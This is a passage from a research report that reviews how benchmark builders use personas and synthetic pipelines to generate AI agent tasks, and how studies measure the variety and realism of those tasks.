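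The team presents the pipeline as a way to keep a benchmark fresh, since anyone can run it again, but the dates in the prompt need updating for each new run. The August 2025 limits fit the period when the team collected most of the agents' reports, from mid-August to early September 2025. The same prompt run a year later would produce questions about a period that newer models might know from training.

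### Building a long task out of short ones

A research question is only text, but a computer task also needs the right files and programs to exist. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, deal with this by having an agent carry out each task as part of generating it. Their pipeline runs in OSWorld, a virtual Ubuntu desktop with ordinary programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. One of their examples goes like this:

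1. The pipeline draws a persona at random from Persona Hub, in this case a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College. GPT-4.1 receives the persona, a screenshot of the desktop and the question "what task would you perform on the computer?" The task must take no more than five simple actions, such as clicks. For the student, GPT-4.1 proposes searching for the college's 2024 academic calendar in Chrome.
2. An agent attempts the task in at most ten steps. GPT-4.1 plans each action, and another OpenAI model works out where on the screen to click.
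3. A verifier model selects the most relevant screenshots and judges whether the agent succeeded. If the agent got only part of the way, a reviser model rewrites the task to match what it did achieve.
4. GPT-4.1 looks at the tasks so far and the latest screenshot and proposes a follow-up. It also sees a list of earlier proposals that the agent failed, with an instruction to propose something simpler. Here the follow-ups are to find the date of the graduation ceremony, open the calendar program, scroll back through the months, create an event and add a reminder.
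5. A summariser model merges the chain into one request. The agent must find the date, create an event called "Graduation Day" with a note about bringing a gown and arriving an hour early, and set a reminder for the day before.

The number of short tasks in the summary determines the difficulty level, from 1 to 6. On average, level 1 tasks take 5 steps and use 1.2 programs, and level 6 tasks take 45 steps and use 3.3 programs. Xie and colleagues generated more than 6,000 tasks this way. A chain with five follow-ups costs about $0.60. They also tried asking for a long task in one go, but their agent could complete few of the hardest tasks made that way.

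This method has an advantage over writing tasks from text alone, because an agent has already carried out each part. But it also limits the tasks to what the generating agent can do. If the agent fails at something, the pipeline rewrites it or replaces it with something easier, so a hard task in this benchmark is mostly a long series of easy ones. A task with one difficult step would tend to drop out. An example is correcting a spreadsheet formula that counts refunds twice, which takes a few clicks once the user has noticed the error.

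The rewriting can also produce tasks that reflect the agent's behaviour more than the persona's needs. The student's task at level 4 includes scrolling the calendar back in month view from March 2025 to June 2024, which an agent looking for the right month might do but a student would hardly ask for. The instruction also shows that the calendar opened at March 2025, so the finished task sets a reminder for a ceremony that took place ten months earlier. Although each step follows sensibly from the one before, the resulting task has no purpose, and the verifier cannot catch this because it checks only whether the agent did what the task said.

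The 6,000 tasks are not independent, because each level of a chain repeats the levels below it. If every chain supplied a task at all six levels, the set contains about 1,000 chains, and an agent that cannot find the college's academic calendar will fail six tasks for the same reason. Xie and colleagues tested models on 50 tasks from each level, so their own results probably contain little of this overlap. Anyone using the whole set would have to treat each chain as a cluster when calculating error bars.

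### Tasks that the rules exclude

Xie and colleagues prohibit tasks that need a login and follow-up tasks that involve sending email or posting on social media. They also instruct the generator to avoid real personal information and anything that changes a website's records, such as a purchase. These precautions make sense for an agent that carries out thousands of tasks on the live web without supervision.

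But they remove much of what people do with computers. Most office workers have to log in to reach their email, shared files, payroll and booking systems. The port manager's berth schedule and the pharmacist's stock list would almost certainly require a login too. Without access to these, the port manager and the pharmacist can do only what anyone could do on a newly installed machine, which is mainly to search the public web and write to a file.

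Another published example fits this description. The persona is a climate-conscious teenager who confronts a parent about the environmental effects of the parent's investments. The teenager finds an article about fossil-fuel companies and makes notes in Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, listing three greener investments and quoting the article. The teenager then enters two rows in a spreadsheet ("Fossil Fuels", 200; "Renewables", 20) and starts to create a pivot table, a tool for summarising large tables.

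The persona explains the topic of this task, and the programs installed on the desktop explain most of the rest. The student's chain also starts with a web search and ends by recording the result in another program. Every persona is given the same desktop, so the screenshot makes the tasks more alike, somewhat as the list of requirements does in *DeepResearchEval*. A builder could reduce this effect by preparing different desktops. The port manager's, for example, could already hold a berth schedule and last week's messages from shipping agents.

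Xie and colleagues describe the set's variety mainly in terms of software. More than 60% of the longest chains use at least two programs, and more than 40% use at least three. They count a benchmark as "multi-domain" if it covers different software environments, such as a browser, an operating system and office programs, whatever the topics are. A benchmark about hundreds of websites therefore has one domain, while a benchmark whose personas are all teenagers could count as multi-domain if its tasks used several kinds of software.

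### Equal shares, random draws and caps

Other benchmarks divide tasks by line of work. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from job roles, such as emergency triage nurse, customs officer and production scheduler, and describes no persona prompt. It has 100 scenarios in 65 domains, grouped into ten industries. A language model simulates the computer systems that each job requires, so an agent can query a hospital's room list or clear a customs declaration without a real system.

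OccuBench and *DeepResearchEval* both use ten broad categories, and it is possible to match most of them roughly.

| Subject | Share of *DeepResearchEval*'s 200 candidates | Share of OccuBench's 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 10% | 19% |
| Software and IT | 10% | 16% |
| Industry and engineering | 10% | 12% |
| Transport | 10% | 11% |
| Education | 10% | 8% |
| Health | 10% | 7% |
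| Politics and public services | 10% | 7% |
| Science | 10% | 4% |
| History | 10% | No category |
| Sports and fitness | 10% | No category |
| Commerce and consumer services | No category | 9% |
| Agriculture and environment | No category | 7% |

The benchmarks have different purposes, so the columns need not agree. An agent that writes reports will get questions about history, while few people need an agent to run a historical event. But neither benchmark bases its shares on records of use, employment figures or the consequences of mistakes.

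**Equal quotas.** *DeepResearchEval* uses 20 candidates per domain, so every listed subject appears. This helps in a small set. In a random draw of 50 personas, a subject that makes up 2% of the pool has a 36% chance of getting none. But equal quotas don't reflect how often people ask about a subject or how much harm bad advice would do. A builder who uses them because the real shares are unknown can still report results by domain.

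Xie and colleagues drew personas at random from Persona Hub and set no quotas for subjects or occupations, so they didn't need a list of either. The benchmark's mix therefore depends on Persona Hub's, and drawing more personas only brings it closer to that mix, including any gaps. Because each persona is equally likely to be drawn, a type of person with many near-identical entries gets more tasks than a type with only a few.

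OccuBench caps each domain at three scenarios. This stops any single domain from dominating, but it sets no minimum and doesn't add domains that are missing from the list. The cap also doesn't limit industries, which range from 4 scenarios for science and research to 19 for business and enterprise. At three scenarios per domain, business must have at least seven domains, while science could have as few as two. Dividing an industry into more domains can therefore give it more scenarios.

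Hu, Zhang and colleagues do not say who chose the scenarios or how they drew the boundaries between domains. One principle they give, which they call irreplaceability, is that most scenarios should be ones that no existing benchmark can test, such as nuclear safety and emergency coordination. This is a good way to fill gaps in the field, but it favours unusual work. Mine ventilation, telescope scheduling and expense auditing each get a scenario, although far more people audit expenses than do either of the other two jobs.

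The simulation also limits which jobs can be on the list. Hu, Zhang and colleagues say their approach can cover "any domain an LLM can understand". Jobs that depend on knowledge a model lacks are hard to include, and a builder may not notice that such a job is simulated badly if the errors look plausible.

The builders planned for variety within each scenario more carefully than a domain quota would require. They wrote 16 non-overlapping sub-topics for every scenario and a reference document on each sub-topic's terminology, workflows and exceptions, from which later steps generate tasks. The final benchmark has 382 tasks, so if each task belongs to one sub-topic, it covers at most a quarter of the 1,600 sub-topics. The builders also discarded tasks that agents always or never solved and kept the hardest remaining version of each task. The benchmark is therefore likely to contain few routine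 cases, which may fill most of a triage nurse's shift.

Industries have unequal numbers of tasks, and this affects how models rank. The published average counts every task equally and puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Qwen 3.5 Plus, 71.5% to 69.9%. If each industry counts equally instead, Qwen leads 71.0% to 70.4%. However, weighting industries equally makes the average less precise, because some industries have few tasks. The science scores are all consistent with a total of 16 tasks, and those 16 would determine a tenth of the result.

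A3-Synth generates the same number of tasks for each website, so the choice of sites determines how much weight each subject gets. If 6 of 20 sites are shops, 30% of the tasks are about shopping. Equal numbers make it easier to compare an agent's performance across sites, but they don't cover each site equally well. Ten tasks might cover everything on a page where residents look up their rubbish collection, but very little of a large travel site that sells flights, hotels and insurance.

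### Starting from a trait, a history or a real user

AgentPersonaBench reverses the usual order by starting from a trait and then finding a persona to match. For example, a builder who wants to test how an agent copes with users who leave out important details could look for a landlord, a nurse and a student who all do this. This ensures that the trait appears, whereas random draws may miss it if it is rare or if short persona descriptions seldom mention it.

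With this approach, a list of traits replaces the list of domains and raises the same questions, starting with which traits to include. If each trait gets the same number of personas, the results show how an agent handles each one, but their average doesn't represent any real group of users, because some traits are much more common than others. Searching for a persona to match each trait can also introduce stereotypes. If the generator always makes the forgetful user elderly and the impatient user an executive, nobody can tell whether an agent struggles with the trait or with the kind of task that comes with it.

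Claw-Anything enriches a persona gradually through simulated events. This report has so far described the port manager in a single phrase. Suppose we add events in which a crane breaks down, a shipping agent disputes a delay charge and a colleague goes on leave. The manager can now ask for help with "the same problem as last week", and the assistant has to work out which problem that is. People often make requests that depend on earlier events, but a one-line persona contains no events for the generator to refer to.

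A simulated history can also narrow a task set without making it less consistent. If the generator tends to produce shortages, it may invent a crane failure, then a resulting backlog, then a complaint about it, and every later task will concern one of these events. In AgentSynth the desktop provides some check on the chain, since a program either opens or doesn't. Simulated events need a comparable check from outside the model, such as a month's log from a real port.

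*Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead combines 50 research tasks in ten domains with 25 profiles of real users to make 250 queries. Each profile supplies the circumstances for a task that already exists, so the benchmark can test whether an agent adapts its answer to the user. The judge in *DeepResearchEval* cannot test this. The amount of variety is also easier to see, because the 250 queries are known to come from 50 tasks, each paired with five profiles on average. In a persona-written set, nobody has counted the underlying tasks in advance.

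*DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from actual requests to the deep research agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, so its builders don't have to guess what people ask for, at least for users of that product. They then reformulate the requests to protect privacy and to make them hard enough to challenge agents for some time. Human reviewers do a final check.

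## Controlled experiments: do personas make generated tasks more varied?

The three published tasks from *DeepResearchEval* share a structure, but we can't tell from them whether GPT-5-mini would have written even narrower tasks without personas. Testing this requires an experiment that removes only the persona and keeps the generator, the filters and the rest of the prompt the same. *Synthetic Prompting* (2023) ran a similar experiment with topic words. Its pipeline gives a model a topic word, a target number of reasoning steps and a chain of reasoning, and asks for a practice question to match. Without the topic word, the questions became less diverse. A persona also gives the generator a new starting point, but this result doesn't show how well a persona would make tasks more varied.

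Experiments on personas themselves mostly measure something other than tasks, such as answers to fixed questions or the opinions of simulated people.

### Instructions from personas and from people

An exception is the first half of *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025), which examines persona-written requests directly. It compares two sets of instructions that models wrote for Persona Hub personas with two sets that people wrote, Dolly and No Robots. One of the model-written sets comes from Persona Hub's own release and the other from Tülu 3, an open project for training language models. All four sets are training data, but each item is a request to an assistant, as a test task would be.

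They used five measures of variety:

- **Compression ratio** is the size of the text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means little variety.
- **Part-of-speech compression ratio** is the same calculation after replacing each word with its grammatical type, which picks up repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ.
- **N-gram diversity** compares the number of distinct words and word sequences with the total number. Higher is more varied.
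- **Self-repetition** measures how much long sequences of words recur in different items.
- **Homogenization** is the average similarity between items according to a language model's embeddings, so it is the closest of the five to a measure of meaning.

| Measure | More varied if | Dolly (people) | No Robots (people) | Persona Hub | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | lower | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.84 | 3.20 |
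| Part-of-speech ratio | lower | 5.84 | 5.13 | 6.21 | 6.30 |
| N-gram diversity | higher | 2.33 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| Self-repetition | lower | 2.95 | 4.10 | 5.73 | 6.96 |
| Homogenization | lower | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The two human-written sets, Dolly and No Robots, are more varied than the persona-written sets on every measure. The difference between the two human sets is a rough guide to how large these gaps are. On part-of-speech patterns, Dolly is closer to Persona Hub than to No Robots, so the gap on this measure may reflect little more than the kind of instruction in each set. On the other four measures, both persona-written sets are further from the nearest human set than the human sets are from each other.

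Besides having different writers, the sets had different purposes and instructions. Kambhatla and colleagues do not report matching them for length or subject, although length affects several of these measures. There is also no set that the same models wrote without personas, so the comparison shows that personas did not bring these models up to human variety, but not whether the models would have been less varied without them.

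Four of the five measures concern wording and grammar. Even the port and pharmacy tasks would look quite different on those four, so a good score would be weak evidence that a set of tasks isn't redundant.

### The same prompts with and without a persona

In their second experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues did include a condition without personas, but they measured answers instead of tasks. They gave models 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly under three conditions: with no persona, with a detailed persona from Persona Hub, and with only the first clause of that persona. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". They repeated each condition with a word limit based on the length of the human answer.

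The effect of a persona depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, self-repetition fell from 0.86 without a persona to 0.59 with a detailed one and 0.54 with a short one. With Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model from Meta, it rose from 1.89 to 2.50 with a detailed persona and 2.39 with a short one. The word limit alone reduced self-repetition much more, to 0.11 in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.52 in Llama. A builder who adds personas and tightens the format together could easily attribute the format's effect to the personas.

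Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase variety in wording, but only in larger models. That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3, where detailed personas improved four of the five measures when there was no word limit. They improved two measures in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and three in the 1-billion and 8-billion versions, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The conclusion that extra detail adds little is better supported, because short and detailed personas gave nearly identical results in every model.

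Homogenization, the measure closest to meaning, hardly changed. One published example suggests why. When asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama 70B recommended Palm Springs under all three conditions, although it is hundreds of miles away. The PR manager's version added influencers and photographs of golf courses as reasons to go, but repeated the mistake.

They also directly compared DeepSeek-V3's answers for short and detailed personas. The answers were more alike when the prompt was longer (a rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that detailed instructions leave less for a persona to influence. The same may be true of task writing, which would explain why so much of Ethan Kim's task came from the list of requirements.

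In other respects, though, answers are a harder test of personas than tasks are, because a question about day trips fixes the subject and a request to write a task leaves it open. A model would seldom write the moving company driver's request about a grand piano without a persona. Personas therefore probably add more variety to the subjects of tasks than to answers, but this experiment can't confirm it.

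### More personas from the same model

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding personas makes simulated people more varied. They built 1,144 personas by combining values of 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and discarding incomplete or contradictory combinations. Eight models then played every persona in three tasks: a 44-question personality inventory, 131 moral scenarios, and short self-introductions. For the inventory, the researchers also had answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

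Each set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues describe the cloud's shape in three ways.

**Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person at least as close to them as their k-th nearest human neighbour, for a fixed k. This measures coverage of human answers to one questionnaire, which is much narrower than coverage of a target distribution.

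**Uniformity** is about clustering. Scatter random probe points over the region that the population occupies, and let U be the sum of their distances to the nearest simulated person. Let W be the sum of distances from an equal number of simulated people to their own nearest neighbours. The Hopkins statistic is

H = U / (U + W)

It is about 0.5 for a random scatter. If the population sits in tight clumps, W is small and H approaches 1.

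**Complexity** estimates how many dimensions the variation really has. On a line, doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it takes in four times as many. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

complexity = −1 / (average of log(r_i / r_k) for i from 1 to k − 1)

The measures are separate because a population can score well on one and badly on another, as a few results for the personality inventory show.

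| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Qwen3-4B covers most of the human range but varies in about half as many dimensions. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, looks the most varied if we ignore coverage, but almost none of its variety resembles that of real people. A task generator could likewise produce many different tasks that nobody would ask for.

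Xiao, Zhang and colleagues then repeated the measurements with between 50 and 1,100 personas. Coverage and complexity rose slightly but stayed far below the human figures, and clustering got worse. They conclude that even a collection the size of Persona Hub would not solve the problem. That extrapolates far beyond 1,100 personas, but the personas were deliberately varied, so repetition among them probably doesn't explain the small gains. The entropy argument suggests a simpler explanation: the model treats many of the personas alike.

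The amount of collapse in this study can't carry over to task writing, because it changed from task to task even within one model. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the neutral option for 83.7% of its answers on the personality inventory, but used the widest range of answers on the moral scenarios. The study also included no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of its models have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

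The self-introductions are closer to task writing because they are free text. On average, the models mentioned the persona's gender in 89% of them and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%. A generator that often left out the same details might write tasks for people of many nationalities who all seem to be of working age and well off. A builder could check for this by asking readers to guess each persona's age and income from the finished task.

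### Longer descriptions

Another option is to describe each persona in more detail. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style, background and further details. Every persona answered the same questions about subjects such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. They averaged the model's final-layer activations (the numbers that layer computes) across each persona's answers, then measured the distance between the personas' averages.

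More detailed personas were less distinct from one another. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean distance between personas fell from 14.38 for the simplest to 5.90 for the richest. It fell by about 54% and 55% in two other models. When the descriptions varied in length but kept the same attributes, the distances did not fall steadily with length. This is evidence against the drop happening only because longer prompts have more text in common. Rewording the descriptions made little difference.

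Distances between activations are only indirect evidence of how varied the finished tasks would be. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested behaviour. They identified groups of people who disagree strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and checked whether models playing those groups disagreed too. The correlations between human and simulated disagreement ranged from about −0.37 to 0.30, so disagreement between human groups was a poor predictor of disagreement between simulated ones. This is evidence that the models misrepresent differences between groups, but not that they would write similar tasks for those groups.

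The choice of attributes mattered as well as their number. On one large Qwen model, personas built from attributes that had held up well in other tests were 15.78 apart on average, compared with 5.88 for personas built from attributes that had not. This fits the examples so far. A pharmacist's decision-making style would probably change a request very little, but last week's stock list could change it completely. So a builder who wants longer personas should add details that affect what the person needs done.

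*Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) found that combining several personas in one prompt could make the generated texts more diverse. The prompts with more personas also contained more example texts, so the gain may have come partly from the examples.

### Choosing personas as a set

Most of these experiments used personas with little or no selection, which is a weak test if the pool is repetitive, as Persona Hub may well be. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated a Vendi Score of 10.4 for 997 Persona Hub personas, so by their measure of similarity the sample contained the equivalent of about ten distinct personas. They therefore used two selection rules to look for sets of five personas that work well together.

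The coverage rule picks five personas so that as many of the others as possible are close to at least one of the five. It finds the smallest distance at which five personas can cover 90% of the pool, then picks the five that cover the most at that distance. The dispersion rule picks five personas so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. It links pairs in order of distance, starting with the furthest apart, and stops when five personas are all linked to one another.

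Selection can only use what is in the pool, so Moon and colleagues also let the pool evolve:

1. Draw five personas at random and keep two as parents: the one furthest from its nearest neighbour and the one in the least crowded region. Repeat until the parents amount to 5% of the pool.
2. Give a language model feedback on how isolated each parent is, and have it rewrite the persona to be more unusual.
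3. Add the new persona to the pool if it is valid and clearly beats its parent on both counts, or if it ranks in the top quarter of the pool on both.
4. Where two new personas are nearly the same, keep the more isolated one, then start again with the larger pool.

The pool grew from 997 to 1,869 personas, and the dispersion rule selected the final five. Neither the evolution nor the selection used the test questions, so the same five personas could be used for any task.

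In the main test, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, listed unusual uses for seven everyday objects, such as a tin can. Each set of 25 uses came either from five personas or from five separate attempts without a persona. In the table below, "region spanned" is the size of the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the answers, after they are rescaled and reduced to five dimensions. "Mean distance" is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers.

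| Prompt | Region spanned | Mean distance | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.42 | 0.188 | 98.4% |
| Five random personas | 1.54 | 0.202 | 99.3% |
| Five chosen by dispersion | 1.96 | 0.202 | 98.6% |
| Five from the evolved pool | 2.53 | 0.214 | 98.5% |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 0.216 | 93.0% |
| Gibberish of the same length | 3.14 | 0.233 | 69.3% |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | 5.15 | 0.179 | 96.8% |
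| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.197 | 97.9% |

Moon and colleagues report that evolved personas increased diversity by 78.8%, from 1.42 to 2.53. Mean distance increased by about 14%, and random personas already provided half of that increase. Both measures rose, so the effect is probably real, but its size depends greatly on the measure used.

Two other rows make the result harder to interpret. Replacing a persona's content words with invented ones produced answers that were more spread out than those from evolved personas, even after the invented words were removed. Nearly a third of those answers were invalid, and removing the invented words left some valid ones as fragments, so this method is unsuitable for writing tasks. But it shows that disrupting the prompt can produce a large diversity score without the model taking on anyone's point of view. Answers from the creativity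 prompt spanned the largest region of any single method, but by mean distance they were less varied than those from the ordinary prompt.

The difference between the two selection rules may matter more to a benchmark builder than the main reported gain. At the distance where the coverage rule's five personas represented 90% of the original pool, the five from the evolved pool represented 0.2%, so the personas most useful for getting unusual ideas were very unlike the rest. The coverage rule's personas spanned a region of 1.50 to 1.58, about the same as random ones. A builder who wants rare requests can use dispersion to find them, but should not treat the resulting mix as typical of users.

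Moon and colleagues also tested personas on five questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. Without a persona, Gemma's 50 answers to each question had an average similarity of 0.946, where 1 is identical. Random personas lowered this to 0.864 and evolved ones to 0.798. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* as evidence that open-ended answers repeat one another both within and across models. If answers do repeat across models, splitting task writing among several models may add less variety than expected.

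### Evolving the program that writes personas

*Breaking Homogeneity* uses the same personas for every subject. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) instead evolved a program that writes new personas for any setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London. The program first assigns each person a position on a few scales that matter in that setting, such as budget or dietary preference, and writes a short description of each person. It then expands all the descriptions into full personas in parallel. Planning the population first lets the program place people at the extremes, where a model would otherwise put few.

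To improve the program, they used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model propose changes to code and keeps the best versions. For each questionnaire in a batch, each version of the program wrote 25 personas, and a model answered the questions as each persona would. AlphaEvolve chose which versions to keep using six measures of spread, including the size of the largest empty region. After 500 rounds, most of the best programs chose positions on the scales by quasi-random sampling, which spaces points more evenly than random sampling does, and wrote the personas in the first person.

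On a personality inventory not used in the search, 100 personas from the best program covered 62.9% of the range of 1,000 real people's answers, compared with 51.5% for personas based on US population statistics. In a similar comparison, real people held out from the same data covered 91.1%.

Their product tests are closer to writing evaluation tasks. Each set of 25 simulated users reacted to a plan from an imaginary AI product, and a judge extracted the problems they raised. One product was a weekly meal service and the other helped people move to London. The table gives the share of known problems that each method found.

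| Source of personas | Meal service | Moving to London |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Starting program, rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| US population statistics | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Original Concordia program | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| A name and nothing else | 15.7% | 46.9% |

Better personas clearly found more problems here. For example, a week of meals may not fit in a shared fridge, and a rental deposit may be due before the first salary is paid. Much of the gain over the original program came from a single rewrite by a strong model. For the meal service, the evolved program's lead over that rewrite is within the margin of error. The US personas did much worse on the London task, as expected from a pool that does not match the target population.

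Paglieri and colleagues calculated the percentages out of the combined list of problems found by all the methods. That list omits any problem that no simulated user raised, so a method could score 100% and still overlook most of what real customers would complain about. The same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the personas and played them, which makes the simulated users more likely to miss the same problems. The scales have a similar limitation because a language model proposed them. A population can be spread perfectly over budget and diet without including anyone who needs to order by telephone.

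### Imagined and explored tasks

Variety can also come from the environment where an agent will work. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of generating tasks for web agents, none of which used personas. The tasks were for training rather than evaluation, but getting a model to write varied tasks is the same problem in both cases.

Self-Instruct gave GPT-4.1 a few examples and had it imagine more tasks. The other three methods let a model look at the website. OS-Genesis clicked on things at random and proposed a task from each change on the page. Explorer began with a rough goal from the homepage and revised it at every step. SynthAgent sorted the buttons, links and boxes on each page into groups by function, such as search or account settings, tried up to two new ones from each group, and proposed a task from what happened. Three judge models then scored samples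 of 100 tasks on how broadly they covered what users might want from the site and how well they avoided repetition.

| Method | Looks at the site | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | No | 69 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| OS-Genesis | Yes | 65 | 83 | 80 | 76 |
| Explorer | Yes | 46 | 54 | 68 | 56 |
| SynthAgent | Yes | 82 | 95 | 88 | 88 |

Explorer looks at the site and still has the lowest average, so looking is evidently not enough. This is probably because all its tasks begin from the same page, much as all the personas in AgentSynth begin from the same desktop. SynthAgent has an advantage because it must visit different functions before it writes any tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent trained on SynthAgent's tasks completed 20.8% of tasks on a standard web benchmark, but only 17.3% when they removed the grouping step.

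Language models assigned the scores, and they disagree about OS-Genesis. GPT-5.1 scores it below imagined tasks, and the other two score it well above them. Even so, the method suggests a useful addition to persona prompts, because a list of personas doesn't show which tasks are missing. With a list of functions taken from the website, a builder can see which functions have no tasks.

### Why the results differ

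These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers that are compatible with every main result above, that 1,000 generated tasks cover 10 kinds without personas, 15 with random personas and 25 with personas carefully chosen as a set, while 1,000 tasks from real users cover 60. Personas add variety, and choosing them as a set adds more, but the generated tasks are still much less varied than human ones. Using ten times as many random personas might only raise 15 kinds to 17.

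The rest of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things, from repeated words to the problems that simulated users raise. Measures based on embeddings can give opposite results on whether people's answers are more varied than a model's. For the three objects with human data in *Breaking Homogeneity*, answers from five people spanned a larger region than Gemma's answers without a persona (2.26 against 1.20) but had a smaller mean distance (0.149 against 0.195).

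A builder can run the missing experiment on their own pipeline by generating a few hundred extra tasks. The same generator would write equal numbers of tasks with no persona, with a topic word, with random personas and with personas chosen as a set, under the same length limit and filters. People who don't know which prompt produced which task would then sort the tasks by the skill each one requires. Topic words are worth including because a list of topics is much easier to check for gaps than a list of people. If topic words produce as many kinds of task as personas do, the personas add little beyond characters and settings.

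## Human ratings and trial runs: are the tasks realistic and possible to carry out?

A varied set of tasks can still include some that nobody could carry out or would want done. To find these, builders ask people to rate a sample of the tasks, or they run an agent on the tasks and examine its failures.

### The questions put to raters

Xie and colleagues had people rate 100 random items from AgentSynth, the persona-based pipeline that joins short computer tasks into long ones, with about 16 items from each difficulty level. Raters answered yes for 91% of the items when asked, "Could a real human user plausibly complete this task using standard software tools?" With 100 items, the margin of error puts that rate between about 84% and 95%. Raters also answered yes for 94% of the items when asked, "Is the task aligned meaningfully with the persona provided to guide task creation?"

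Xie and colleagues call the first measure "feasibility and realism", but its wording is mostly about feasibility. Raters would answer yes for the student's reminder for a graduation ceremony ten months in the past, because anyone can create that calendar entry. They did not have to consider whether anyone would want it.

People also attempted 20 tasks from the hardest level and completed 70% of them. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence of how far agents lag behind people. But people could have failed the other 30% because they made mistakes or because the tasks are impossible as written, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

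Seven experts with doctorates independently judged all 155 *DeepResearchEval* tasks that had passed the filters against criteria for deep research, including several rounds of search, evidence from multiple sources and substantial analysis. At least four of the seven approved 80% of the tasks, but all seven approved only 9%. The published distribution implies that the average expert approved about 70%.

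These criteria largely repeat the instructions in the task-writing prompt, so the experts mainly checked whether GPT-5-mini had followed those instructions. None of the listed criteria concerns what professionals actually ask. For example, Ethan Kim, the invented engineer, could realistically ask why a competitor's gateway kept failing certification, but the question might fail this review if a single test report answered it.

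In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) asked about realism more directly. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios that test how a model behaves under pressure, such as whether it sticks to a valid criticism after the user claims expertise. People wrote some of the scenarios and reviewed others that automated tools had written. The tools start from a behaviour to test, so this is evidence about model-written scenarios in general, not persona-written tasks.

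The two researchers recruited 100 participants with AI experience through their employer, Prolific, which finds people for studies. Each of 100 scenarios was rated from 1 to 5 by five participants.

| Dimension | What the raters judged | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the user's intent is clear | 4.35 |
| Relevance | How important it is for AI to handle the situation well | 4.23 |
| Scenario fit | Whether the scenario tests the behaviour it claims to test | 4.17 |
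| Naturalness | Whether the exchange feels realistic | 3.91 |
| Plausibility | How likely the scenario is in real AI use | 3.86 |

The reported overall realism score of 4.10 is the average of all five scores, but only the last two are about realism, and they average 3.89. Petrova and Burden attribute the low plausibility score to scenarios that are deliberate attacks, such as attempts to get around a model's safety rules. This is a fair explanation, but the study had no real conversations for comparison. Real requests can also look odd to an outsider, so we can't tell whether a plausibility score of 3.86 is low.

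### Why plausible tasks can make an unrepresentative set

Raters judge whether each task could occur, one task at a time, so they can miss that the whole set is narrow. If a builder generates 200 versions of the pharmacist's drug shortage task, each with a different drug and ward, a rater could reasonably approve all of them even though the set covers almost nothing else that pharmacists ask.

At best, a realism rating estimates the share of generated tasks that no user would set. It can't measure the error caused by tasks missing from the generated set, because the raters never see them.

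Keeping only the highest-rated tasks may make a set narrower. A request about a half-remembered song would probably get a low score for clarity, since the user can't say exactly what they want. People do make such requests, but filtering on clarity would remove them.

### Why fit to a persona is not realism

A task can also suit its persona and still be unrealistic. One of AgentSynth's published examples starts with a whistleblower who anonymously reports an art dealer's illegal operations. The agent has to read the instructions for SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to journalists anonymously, and write a tip saying that the dealer sold a forged artwork for $12,000. It then has to create the invoice that it will submit as evidence, using a presentation program and exporting the result as a PDF.

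The task is clearly about this persona, and anyone with the software could complete it. But the persona has to fabricate an invoice that a real whistleblower would already have. This is probably because the task-writing prompt calls for "mock-up information" to make tasks specific, and the desktop holds no documents about the dealer. An agent that refused to fabricate evidence would fail the task.

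The largest recent test of whether models behave like their assigned personas studied simulated users, not task writers. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, built 8.3 billion persona records for models to act out in surveys, chatbot conversations, websites and apps. They tested ten behavioural attributes in each setting, with five personas at one extreme of the attribute and five at the other, for a total of 400 trials. A language model then judged whether the recorded behaviour matched the persona's description.

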